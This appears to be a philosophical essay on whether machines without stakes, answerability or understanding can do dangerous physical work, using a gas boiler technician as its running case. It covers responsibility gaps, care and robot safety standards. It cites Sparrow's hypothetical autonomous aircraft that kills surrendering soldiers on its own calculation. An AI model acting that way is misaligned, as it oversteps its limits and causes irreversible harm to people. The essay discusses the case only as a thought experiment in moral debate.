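# Whether machines without stakes or understanding can be trusted with consequential physical work

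## What is being asked, and the terms it depends on

Consequential physical work is work on bodies, materials, vehicles or plant in which a mistake can cause serious or irreversible harm. A modest example is relighting a gas boiler that heats a block of flats and has gone out overnight. Its controller tried to light the burner, detected no flame, shut the gas valve and locked out. The instructions require a person to inspect the boiler before anyone resets it. A technician tests the air for gas, finds out why the flame failed, lets the fan clear the combustion chamber, lights the burner and watches the flame until she is satisfied with it. If she lights it too early, gas that has collected in the chamber can explode. If she leaves it burning with too little air, it gives off carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that a faulty flue can let into the flats above.

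Now a supplier offers the landlord a machine that would do the whole visit in her place.

The technician brings three things to the job that the machine, on the usual view, lacks. She has a stake, meaning that she stands to lose or gain by the outcome. She is standing next to the boiler, her licence and wages depend on her work, and she may well care whether the people upstairs survive. She also has answerability, meaning that others can fairly demand that she explain, justify and make good what she did. If a tenant ends up in hospital, the family can ask her why she did not wait another minute, and she can give them a reason or admit that she had none. Finally, she understands combustion well enough to know that a lazy yellow flame on a gas burner usually means too little air, and to work out what to do about a fault that no manual describes.

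### One objection or three

People who object to the machine tend to run the three absences together. Written out, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. Relighting the boiler can kill people if the worker does it badly.
2. Whoever does such work should have something to lose by it, be answerable for it and understand it.
3. The machine has nothing to lose, cannot answer for what it does and does not understand combustion.
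4. So the landlord should not give the machine the job.

Some philosophers and engineers dispute premise 3. But the argument depends mostly on premise 2, whose "should" can mean different things.

The claim that such machines can't be trusted may be a prediction that they will work badly. The reasoning is that people take care because they would suffer for their carelessness, and cope with surprises because they know how the process behaves, so a machine with neither stakes nor understanding will make more mistakes. In principle, anyone can check this by counting explosions and poisonings per thousand visits under each arrangement, though this is difficult when the harms are rare.

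Or the worry may be that no one will answer for the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine makes an error once in a million visits and a flat fills with carbon monoxide. The family wants someone to answer for it, but the machine cannot, the landlord followed the instructions, and the maker tested the product thoroughly and had no way to foresee this fault. Writers call a harm of this kind a responsibility gap. A better safety record makes such cases rarer, but there is still no one to answer for those that remain. To meet the worry, some person or firm would have to take responsibility beforehand, on terms that are fair to them.

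Even if the machine is safer than the technician and its maker is contractually bound to answer for everything, someone may still object that it is wrong to leave sleeping tenants' lives to a thing for which their deaths would mean nothing. This is a claim about how people ought to treat one another, so accident statistics neither support nor refute it. It is the hardest of the three objections to defend, because its defender has to say exactly what the tenants lose when they are both safer and fully compensated.

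A stake matters to all three arguments, but for different reasons. It gives the worker a motive for care, it lets punishment affect the worker, and it makes the tenants' deaths matter to the worker. Proof that machines drive more safely than people, who have their own lives to lose, would therefore weaken the prediction about quality but leave the other two arguments largely unaffected. This is why an engineer with good crash data and a philosopher worried about blame can easily talk past each other.

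### The slide from 1979

The best-known early statement of the worry about answerability is a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. It states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

The evidence for the slide's origin is thin. A blog post, Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), traces the image to a social media post of 17 February 2017. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to the same account. The account's owner said that the page came from internal training in 1979 and that a flood had destroyed it in 2019; according to another report, it had turned up among a father's work papers. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where the reference desk searched the collection several times without finding it. That proves little, since branch offices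 apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The date and the IBM connection therefore rest on one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. Later writers often omit this caveat. For example, a philosophy post, Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), opens by presenting the slide as a plain fact about 1979. The principle itself may well be that old, since Book and Sword remembers hearing it from earlier days in computer science.

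The slide's argument assumes, without saying so, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable. "Accountable" is also ambiguous. Swannell, in *Don’t let machines make decisions*, distinguishes being able to justify a decision from being punishable for it. A computer might justify its decisions well, if it can report its own decision process more fully than a person could. But it can't be punished in the way an employee can, because the threat of losing a bonus or being sacked wouldn't motivate it. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks people usually mean punishable. He replies that social punishment is only a means to a goal, and that the people in charge of a computer can monitor and correct it far more invasively than they could any employee.

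If Masley is right, the slide's complaint reduces to the prediction about quality, because punishment matters for improving the work, and there are better ways to improve a machine's work. The other side can reply that a bereaved family demanding an explanation wants more than better boilers next year. Nothing in the slide settles this disagreement. The slide also concerns management decisions, many of which, unlike an explosion, can be reversed later.

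### Trust, responsibility and agency

Philosophers divide what we ordinarily call "trust" into reliance and trust. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, without claiming that it owes us anything. Trust is relying on someone who can recognise an obligation to us and who wrongs us by failing to meet it. The distinction comes from Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which tells the two apart by how we react to failure. We are disappointed when something we merely relied on fails, but we feel betrayed when someone we trusted fails us. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

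Baier explained trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. The definition above requires slightly less. The technician may dislike every tenant in the building and still know that she owes them a safe boiler.

So the tenants rely on the thermostat and trust the technician. If the machine cannot recognise an obligation, nobody can trust it, however well it works. But that follows from the meaning of "trust" and does not settle who should relight the boiler. It is still an open question whether reliance is good enough for work like this, and whether the tenants could instead trust the people responsible for the machine.

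"Responsible" has at least four senses (the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up a similar list in the 1960s), and a death from the slide's supposed year helps to distinguish them. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was having problems, and someone asked Robert Williams, who was 25, to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. The plant had a tagging procedure for its robots, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, but nobody had taught it to him.

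Causal responsibility means having brought the harm about, and the vehicle had it in the way a falling rock might. Role responsibility comes with a job, so whoever was assigned to teach the tagging procedure had it every day, not only on the day of the accident. Moral responsibility means being a fair target of praise or blame, and it depends here on who knew what. A supervisor who sent Williams up knowing that the vehicles were live would deserve blame, but one who had good reason to think they were switched off might not. Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to pay or be punished for a harm, with or without moral fault. Many years later, the manufacturer paid damages to Williams's estate in a settlement. A legislature can place liability largely where it likes, so having to pay does not show that anybody was to blame.

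"Agent" also has two senses. A minimal agent senses its surroundings, selects actions and pursues goals, whether or not anyone can blame it for the results. A moral agent can grasp moral reasons, and others can fairly hold it responsible for its acts. A dog and a driverless taxi are both minimal agents. The boiler's controller, which detects a flame and feeds or cuts the gas accordingly, is a borderline case. The technician is an agent in both senses. The proposed machine would need only minimal agency to do her job, and evidence that it plans, adapts and recovers from mistakes is evidence only of minimal agency.

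### What machines did unaided by the end of 2026

Driving is where machines have gone furthest without a person steering them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, on the state regulator's data as given by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The company's own figures, which El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) relays, cover 271.3 million driverless miles and put its injury crashes well below those of human drivers in the same areas. In November, however, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways after two incidents, in one of which three of them drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways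 after ban in California*, reported. Heavy lorries are at an earlier stage. Aurora Innovation hauls freight in Texas with no driver in the cab and counts more than 500,000 driverless miles, but with a fleet of only about 30 trucks, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*

Factories have far more machines, five million according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most industrial robots are simple compared with a robotaxi. Often the robot is just an arm that does only what its program for the production line specifies, with a fence to keep people away.

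Humanoid robots are the most likely candidates for work in a boiler room because they are built for spaces designed for people, but most are still being tested. Shipments quadrupled in 2026, yet *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) notes that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms. One humanoid loaded 90,000 parts over eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, but it repeated a single operation in a space BMW had prepared for it. A different part or an unexpected position can slow or stop such a robot, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98 per cent at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, where each cycle takes the robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. Two failures in a hundred may be tolerable in loading bearings, but probably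 not in a gas technician's work.

Results from homes are weaker still. The robot maker Figure says its humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) compares this with 9 per cent for a model without the company's data on human behaviour. 1X's NEO, another home robot on sale, is only 60 to 70 per cent autonomous, according to a litigator on Mondaq, and a remote operator in a headset does the rest. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). An experimental system called SRT-H carried out a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal by itself and succeeded in all eight trials, but on animal tissue outside a living body (HuffPost Greece, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*).

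No international safety standard yet exists for humanoids at work. In its proposal for one, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained that existing standards do not fit because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving about, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry. Balancing creates a new hazard, because cutting the power stops most machines safely but can make a two-legged robot fall over. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

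Even then, the draft may not cover the boiler. ISO describes its scope as limited to industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A locked boiler room might qualify, but the draft also excludes potentially explosive atmospheres, including gas, and a gas leak would create one in the boiler room.

ISO is revising its personal care standard for robots in the home, but the proposed update sets no limits and offers no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Zhou and Zhang (2026) reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry invited comment in December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards covering mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter and set out a management framework for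 developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The code would help an investigator establish which robot was present, and the framework would assign roles, but neither would show who, if anyone, deserved blame.

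## The view that a worker must have something to lose

New standards may settle how a humanoid robot should balance, but many people who distrust the boiler machine have the simpler objection that, unlike the technician, it would not suffer in any way for botching the job. On this view, nobody should do dangerous work unless a bad result would be bad for them too.

A worker can have something to lose in at least five ways, and she can have one kind of stake without the others:

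- Her body may be in danger. A pilot, for example, sits in the aircraft she is flying.
- She may lose money, or her licence to work on gas.
- She may lose her reputation, or have to bear blame and the shame that goes with it.
- Her continued existence depends on what she does, in a more general sense than the danger of this one job. Like any living thing she has to keep finding food, air and warmth, and she dies if she stops.
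- She may care about the outcome itself, and want the people upstairs to live whatever happens to her.

Writers who say that machines have nothing at stake usually mean only one or two of these. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, relies mostly on danger to the body and loss of money. The American philosopher John Haugeland began with shame and later moved to care, in the sense of a commitment to getting things right. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith and the computer scientist Terry Winograd took up his argument and also rely on care. The philosopher Hans Jonas and a school of cognitive scientists called enactivists rely on the need to stay alive.

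Caring about an outcome is different from having something to lose, though the two are easily confused. A technician may fear for her licence without caring what happens to the tenants, and a retired neighbour may care very much although nothing will happen to him either way. Philosophy Now's review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains Smith's complaint that machines do not care by saying that they have no "skin in the game", Taleb's phrase for exposure to loss.

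### Hammurabi's builder

The exposure argument is very old. Under the laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, a builder was put to death if his bad work made a house collapse and kill its owner. If the collapse killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. If it destroyed only property, the builder had to replace it and rebuild the house at his own expense.

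Taleb's *Skin in the Game* (2018) treats having something to lose as a rule for managing risk. A builder knows more than any inspector about the foundations, and he can save money by making them weak, because they may still hold for years. If he shares in the harm from a collapse, he no longer profits by hiding the weakness. Taleb adds that exposure to harm also gradually removes reckless drivers and pilots, who tend to die in their own crashes, even if nobody's motives change.

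The technician has good reason to let the fan finish clearing the combustion chamber, since she is standing next to the boiler and an explosion would hit her first. Standing there gives her much less reason to worry about carbon monoxide, which may reach the flats after she has gone home. For that hazard, the landlord needs something like Hammurabi's penalty, which can be imposed on her later.

Hammurabi's law, though, punished the builder rather than his tools. By Taleb's reasoning, the person who should bear the risk is whoever knows about the hidden weaknesses and could profit by leaving them in place. With the boiler machine, that is mainly the maker, and perhaps a landlord who skips the maintenance. The argument therefore counts against a maker who sells ten thousand machines and leaves the tenants to bear the accidents, but it doesn't require the machine to have a stake.

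Taleb's point about removing bad performers applies less well to machines. A faulty software version can be running in every building before anyone withdraws it, while a careless technician endangers only the buildings she visits.

Remote surgery is a difficult case for the view that a worker's own body must be at risk. In September 2001 a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, using robotic arms and a fibre-optic link. A mistake during the operation could not have physically harmed the surgeons. Surgeons at the bedside are in little more danger, and few people think their safety makes them unfit to operate.

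A defender of this view can reply that surgeons have licences and reputations to lose. Legislators can even add physical danger to a job that carries none. Under Hammurabi's laws, a surgeon who killed a patient of high rank could lose his hand. On this reply, a worker needs something to lose, but the loss needn't be physical.

A dying surgeon who has no money worries and will be gone before anyone can review the operation has almost nothing left to lose. Many patients would still accept her if they were sure she cared whether they lived. A surgeon who cares only about her career has a lot to lose, but she has a reason to operate well only where a failure would show. I think having something to lose is a substitute for care, which we use because anyone can claim to care and it is hard to check.

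A stake can also make work more dangerous. Suppose the technician lights the burner too early, and a small bang that nobody else hears loosens a joint in the flue. She may lose her licence if she reports it. The leak may not show for months, and by then someone else may have serviced the boiler. A heavier penalty gives her more reason to keep quiet. A machine with nothing to lose has no such motive, although its maker may have one.

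Defenders of Taleb's view can answer that a good penalty punishes a builder for a collapse, not for admitting a fault. Hammurabi's builder could escape the worst penalty by repairing a leaning wall in time, at his own expense. This works if a worker loses less by admitting a fault early than by being found out later, which requires that investigators can trace the harm to the right person. They usually can when a house collapses, but a loose flue joint is much harder to trace.

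Someone who bases trust on a worker's care for others can answer that the technician may hide the loose joint out of fear for her licence, wages or good name, but that concern for the tenants gives her a reason to report it. Finding out which motive is stronger in practice would take evidence about how people respond to incentives. The objection does show that giving workers something personal to lose can work against their concern for others.

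### Haugeland on being right or wrong

The philosophers who treat care as central claim it does more than make workers try harder. Haugeland held that a system that does not care cannot really be right or wrong about anything.

Haugeland's best-known line comes from his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, recounts one of the essay's examples. A friend of Haugeland's kept a white rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it and it ran up inside her trouser leg, so she had to let down her jeans, "very sheepishly", in front of delighted passers-by. A German translator would have to choose among several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that only a translator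 who appreciated the embarrassment would choose correctly, and that appreciating it requires a sense of self that such moments can injure.

This view has not held up as a prediction about translation. Language models now translate such stories fluently, and nobody has shown that they can be embarrassed. A stake that seemed necessary for good translation turned out not to be, so we should be more cautious about similar predictions for physical work.

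Haugeland's later argument does not depend on what machines can translate. He summarised it in an interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), and it goes roughly like this:

1. A thought is about a thing only if it can be right or wrong about that thing, and the thing itself settles which.
2. For there to be a real difference between right and wrong, someone has to put their claims at risk and treat a conflict with the world as a problem.
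3. Treating a conflict as a problem takes commitment to getting the thing right. Someone who doesn't care about the conflict just carries on.
4. Commitment takes the ability to accept responsibility for one's standards and, at the limit, to give up one's whole approach when it keeps failing.
5. Computers cannot accept responsibility.
6. So computers are not right or wrong about anything on their own account. Their outputs have meaning only because people give them meaning, as people do with the marks on a map.

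Haugeland's example for steps 2 and 3 is science. Scientific laws rule out most conceivable results, and experiments could produce one of them anyway. Someone who was indifferent when that happened would not be a scientist. Haugeland offers this as a special case of how all thought works, but a critic could accept it for science and reject the generalisation.

In step 4, Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility means giving a damn whether theory and observation agree, and working until they do. The deeper kind means facing the possibility that the whole approach may have to be abandoned. Haugeland connects it with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, when a science can no longer solve its problems by its accepted methods. He thinks the deeper kind is necessary only sometimes and in some people, but that without it there would be no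 original meaning at all.

A boiler technician can need both kinds of responsibility. If her meter shows no carbon monoxide but a tenant complains of headaches, ordinary responsibility makes her recheck the meter and the flue. She needs the deeper kind, which most visits don't require, if everything passes and a second tenant falls ill. She may then have to give up the assumption behind all her work so far, that a boiler that passes these tests is safe. She would have to shut down the heating and admit that she may have missed the same fault in other buildings.

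Haugeland supports step 5 by arguing that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. Someone might answer that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls that idea "absurd, and even vile", but this doesn't show that it is false.

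Haugeland's point about refusal also seems open to a reply he himself makes to the philosopher John Searle in the same interview. Searle had argued that a man who follows English instructions for answering questions in Chinese does not thereby understand Chinese, and so neither does a computer. Haugeland replies that this is beside the point, because nobody expected the processor to understand; the hope was that the whole system would. Similarly, the processor cannot refuse an instruction, just as a neuron cannot refuse to fire, but it would take a further argument to show that the whole system cannot refuse either.

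Step 6 may also claim too much. The philosopher Josefa Toribio, revising Haugeland's position, distinguishes malfunction from two kinds of mistake. A flame detector with a broken wire is malfunctioning. A working detector may still signal a flame when it is exposed only to the glow of hot firebrick. This would be an example of what she calls mindless misrepresentation, a mistake for which nobody can hold the system responsible. A technician who sees the same glow and assumes that the burner is lit makes a cognitive error, for which she is responsible. If Toribio is right, a machine can misrepresent the world without caring about it. Haugeland's argument would then show that the boiler machine is not responsible for its mistakes, but not that it will make more of them.

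### Reckoning, judgment and care

Smith turned Haugeland's argument into a warning about which jobs to give to machines. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment. He defined judgment for a talk, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, as dispassionate and deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and fits the situation at hand. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes the requirement that links this to Haugeland, which is that a system has to distinguish appearance from reality and "must care about the difference". Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning where the situation needed judgment, and that they would come to expect only reckoning of one another.

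Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an early AI program that might suggest treating an infected kidney by putting it in boiling water. Boiling would kill the infection but also the patient, and the program has no contact with the world in which the patient's death matters.

Much of a visit to the boiler is reckoning in Smith's sense, such as checking whether the meter reads below the limit and whether the fan has run for long enough. But suppose the technician finds a flue joint that might be leaking. It is January, there is a newborn on the second floor, and the part will not arrive until Monday. She has to decide whether to leave the heating off and what to do for the people who will be cold, and she can't settle either question by reading an instrument.

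Smith gives no test for telling the two kinds of task apart, and many jobs contain some of each. A landlord could let the machine light the burner and have it call a person about the doubtful joint. Smith would probably not object, since according to Hauser he recommends keeping human judgment involved in the use of reckoning systems. He argues against letting the machine work alone, which is what the supplier is offering.

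Hauser also asks what Smith would say about people who lack judgment, since people were racist and sexist long before anyone tried to remove those biases from software. A more ordinary example is the boiler technician who is thinking about dinner on her tenth call of the day. She may be reckoning too, and less accurately than the machine. Smith can reply that judgment is the standard "to which human thinking should aspire", and that the distracted technician recognises this standard and can meet it again. The landlord will still want to know how often technicians meet it, and what happens to the tenants when they don't.

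Around 1970, Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English, but he later became a critic of the approach behind it. In *Machines of Caring Grace*, Winograd (2024) argues that care is a foundation of human meaning rather than a form of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine is no closer to having it. In *What's up with AI*, the slides for a talk, Winograd (2025) lists ten supposed differences between people and computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then adds care as his own answer.

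He compares AI to a bureaucracy where the official understands your concern but has to follow the rules. He says the people who design bureaucracies leave out human judgment on purpose, even when the decision will shape someone's life.

The boiler case supports both sides of this comparison. A machine that followed its rules and left the heating off would do nothing for the newborn, whereas the technician might borrow electric heaters. But the lockout is there to stop people from acting on sympathy. A caretaker who pities the freezing tenants may press the reset button repeatedly, and each failed attempt can let more gas into the chamber. The caretaker's concern then endangers the tenants, and a controller that stays locked however much they plead protects them. This is compatible with Winograd's practical conclusion that machines should support the people who care, since a safety valve can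 do that without caring itself.

### Why anything matters to anyone

The argument so far has assumed that things matter to people without explaining why. One explanation is that people can die. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023), an essay on Haugeland and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, says that we have to get things right because our possibilities shrink when we get them wrong, and in the end we die. A computer, by contrast, doesn't care where its next hour of electricity comes from.

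Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, based a fuller argument on biology in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing keeps its form only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of, and it soon dies if it stops taking in food and air. Because it has to keep itself alive, some things are good for it and others are bad. Jonas thought that purpose and concern begin with this need. He rejected the view, common among early theorists of feedback, that a torpedo has a purpose when it corrects its course towards a ship. In his terms, the torpedo serves a purpose without having one, because hitting or missing makes no difference to it.

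The boiler illustrates his point. Its gas flame lasts only as long as it takes in new fuel and air, rather like an organism, but it does nothing to find them. The controller acts, but it doesn't need the flame and would remain intact on a shelf. A bacterium swimming towards sugar combines the two, since it acts to get what it needs to continue existing.

Enactivists have developed this idea. Their school takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves. On their account, sugar is food only because there are organisms that live on it. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-maintenance alone gives an organism only two conditions, alive and dead. For things to go better or worse for the organism, it must also detect that it is nearing the point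 where it can no longer maintain itself, and act before it gets there.

If this is right, it explains why things can matter to the technician but not to the machine. It is much less clear how that helps the tenants. Carbon monoxide in a second-floor flat doesn't threaten the technician's own life. A rat has everything that Jonas describes, but that doesn't make it trustworthy with a gas valve. The need to stay alive is therefore at most a precondition for the kind of care that tenants want, and enactivists would say that the rest comes from living with other people.

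Even if having something to lose is only a precondition for trust, it can make a worker less likely to do what is needed. A technician who smells gas has good reason to run, while a machine with no life to lose could go in and close the valve.

People also dispute whether engineers could give a machine needs of its own, and not everyone who stresses care wants them to try. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), a post by a former doctoral student of Haugeland's teacher Hubert Dreyfus, describes care as involvement in a world where some things matter and others are trivial, which is more than affection. It also reports a friend's worry that a machine that could really care might not care about the same things we do.

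### Whether care is more than checking

"Care" may be just a name for certain good habits. A technician who cares tests the air before she starts, waits for the fan, watches the flame for longer than she has to and changes her mind when the readings don't fit. An engineer could build all of these habits into a machine, and it would not skip any of them to get home sooner.

Smith would reply that the machine still lacks something, because it doesn't care whether a flame is safe or dangerous. That may be true, but if the machine checks and corrects exactly as a caring person would, the tenants are just as safe, and the objection gives no reason to expect more accidents.

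Haugeland's deeper responsibility is a better reply, because it identifies a difference in behaviour. A machine that checks its work compares the readings with a standard that somebody else chose, and it may never check whether this was the right thing to measure. An engineer can partly address this by programming the machine to stop and call a person after several results that it cannot explain. Haugeland would call that one more rule, and he would have a point, since someone had to decide in advance what counts as unexplained, but the rule might be enough for the tenants.

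Care also has no fixed list of things to check. Suppose a child has taped a drawing over the air vent in the boiler room door. The technician's instructions don't mention drawings, but she notices it because she wants the tenants to be safe and knows that a burner needs air, and she takes it down. If care is a disposition, it is one to look for whatever might hurt the tenants, including things nobody thought to write down. A machine with a very long list, or one that has learned from a very large number of boiler rooms, could still miss the drawing.

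Unlike Smith's reply, this one makes a prediction that anyone can test by taping drawings over vents. Epoché Magazine's essay agrees with Haugeland that computers don't give a damn, but it notes that driverless cars brake for obstacles that no programmer listed, and it grants that "simulated responsibility keeps us safer" even if the appearance of responsibility is an illusion. Only trials in unfamiliar conditions can show how far the imitation extends beyond the situations that a machine has learned from.

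## The view that a machine leaves no one to answer for harm

Suppose the boiler machine passes those trials. It finds the drawings taped over vents, never rushes a job, and poisons fewer tenants than technicians do. It will still occasionally kill someone. Some philosophers argue that nobody will be responsible for that death, and that a good safety record doesn't make up for this.

The argument goes back to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. According to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), Matthias was concerned with machines that work without close supervision and adapt to their surroundings in ways nobody fully determined in advance. A mechanical loom needs little supervision but doesn't adapt. If it crushes a hand in ordinary use, someone failed to foresee the danger or guard against it, and an investigator knows roughly where to look. A learning machine may do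 something its designers could not have predicted, even when it is working normally and performing very well overall.

Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine will sometimes cause harms that no person could have foreseen or prevented.
3. So no person is morally responsible for those harms.
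4. The machine isn't morally responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. But someone ought to be responsible for them.
6. So learning machines create responsibility gaps.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate the familiar idea in premise 1 with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she had the car checked regularly and had no warning, she is not to blame for the damage. But nobody would say that her accident leaves a responsibility gap, so premise 5 is needed to explain how the machine's case differs. Matthias thought that holding no one responsible when a machine causes harm while working as designed would violate "our sense of justice and the moral framework of society". Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes the result as a dilemma in which we either use learning machines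 and accept harms that no one is responsible for, or do without them.

### Punishing what cannot suffer

Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known example in 2007. In it, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer controlled the decision. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

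Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the enemy's deaths. It isn't obvious that a similar requirement applies to relighting boilers, so anyone who wants to ban the boiler machine on these grounds needs a separate argument that it does.

Sparrow argues that the aircraft itself cannot be blamed because it cannot be punished. He says an agent must be a possible target of punishment to be morally responsible. Punishment means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, and machines cannot suffer.

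This may be too strict a condition for responsibility. A technician who recklessly causes an explosion and dies in it cannot be punished, but she may still be to blame. Sparrow could reply that she was at least the kind of being that can suffer. Either way, premise 4 does not depend on his claim. Most philosophers in this debate assume that current machines lack some ability that moral agency requires, such as grasping moral reasons, and lacking it would be enough to excuse the machines.

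In a 2016 paper, Danaher argued that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody is a suitable target, the desire remains, creating what he called a retribution gap. People may then blame an engineer who took every precaution, or blame the machine and overlook a manager who was at fault. A manufacturer could encourage them to blame the machine. If people often see harms go unpunished, they may also lose trust in the law.

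Kneer and Christen tested how people assign responsibility in Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online and excluded 91 who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, leaving 307. Each participant read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory and a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

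They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. But they held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large by convention.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot by | General more responsible with AI pilot by |
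|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan, although Sparrow had predicted that people would baulk at calling a machine morally responsible. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human-pilot and AI versions, so participants seem to have moved some of the responsibility to the general and left the rest with the machine. The general who sent the AI was still rated less responsible than a human pilot, so the person blamed most received less blame when a machine replaced the pilot.

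Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher. It suggests that people keep looking for someone responsible when a machine does the killing, and that they may settle on the machine, but it is weaker evidence of a wish for retribution, because the questions were about responsibility, not punishment. A deliberate massacre is also very different from a misread flame. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people blame machines less than humans for the same act, and the answer seems to depend heavily on context.

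### What else can be missing

Blame is only one of the things that a harmed person may look for and not find. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Kneer and Christen summarise. Each could arise in physical work:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame. The boiler machine misreads a flame in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and a tenant dies.
- **Moral accountability.** The people involved can't explain what happened, because the system is too complex or opaque. A surgical robot cuts a bile duct, and the surgeon in charge cannot tell the patient why it moved as it did.
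- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. A city lets software set the chlorine level in its drinking water, residents fall ill, and no official can say why the level changed.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a machine don't recognise their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. A site manager lets labourers walk behind a self-driving excavator because he assumes that the maker has dealt with the danger, while the maker assumes that he will keep people away.

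Better records might help the surgeon and the city official, but the building site needs someone to assign the job of keeping people clear of the machine and to train whoever has it. People can fail to do this even when the machine doesn't learn, as Robert Williams's death at the Ford plant shows.

None of this would give us someone to blame for the misread flame. A legislature could decide who pays, but Vallor and Vierkant doubt that payment is always enough. They imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. If the company paid a fine but no one in particular was to blame, that would probably not satisfy the victims or restore anybody's trust.

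### The person who chose the machine

Johannes Himmelreich and others dispute premise 2, that no person could have prevented the harm. Whoever installed the machine knew that it was unpredictable and could have decided against it, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular death. The landlord, for example, could have used the available technician instead.

But keeping the technician might kill more tenants. If the landlord had good evidence that the machine was safer, he was right to choose it, and he seems no more to blame than a doctor who prescribes the best available drug and loses a patient to a rare side effect. Himmelreich's reply works well against a landlord who bought an untested machine because it was cheap, but it is much less convincing against one who was trying to protect his tenants. Matthias's argument was always about machines that do better overall.

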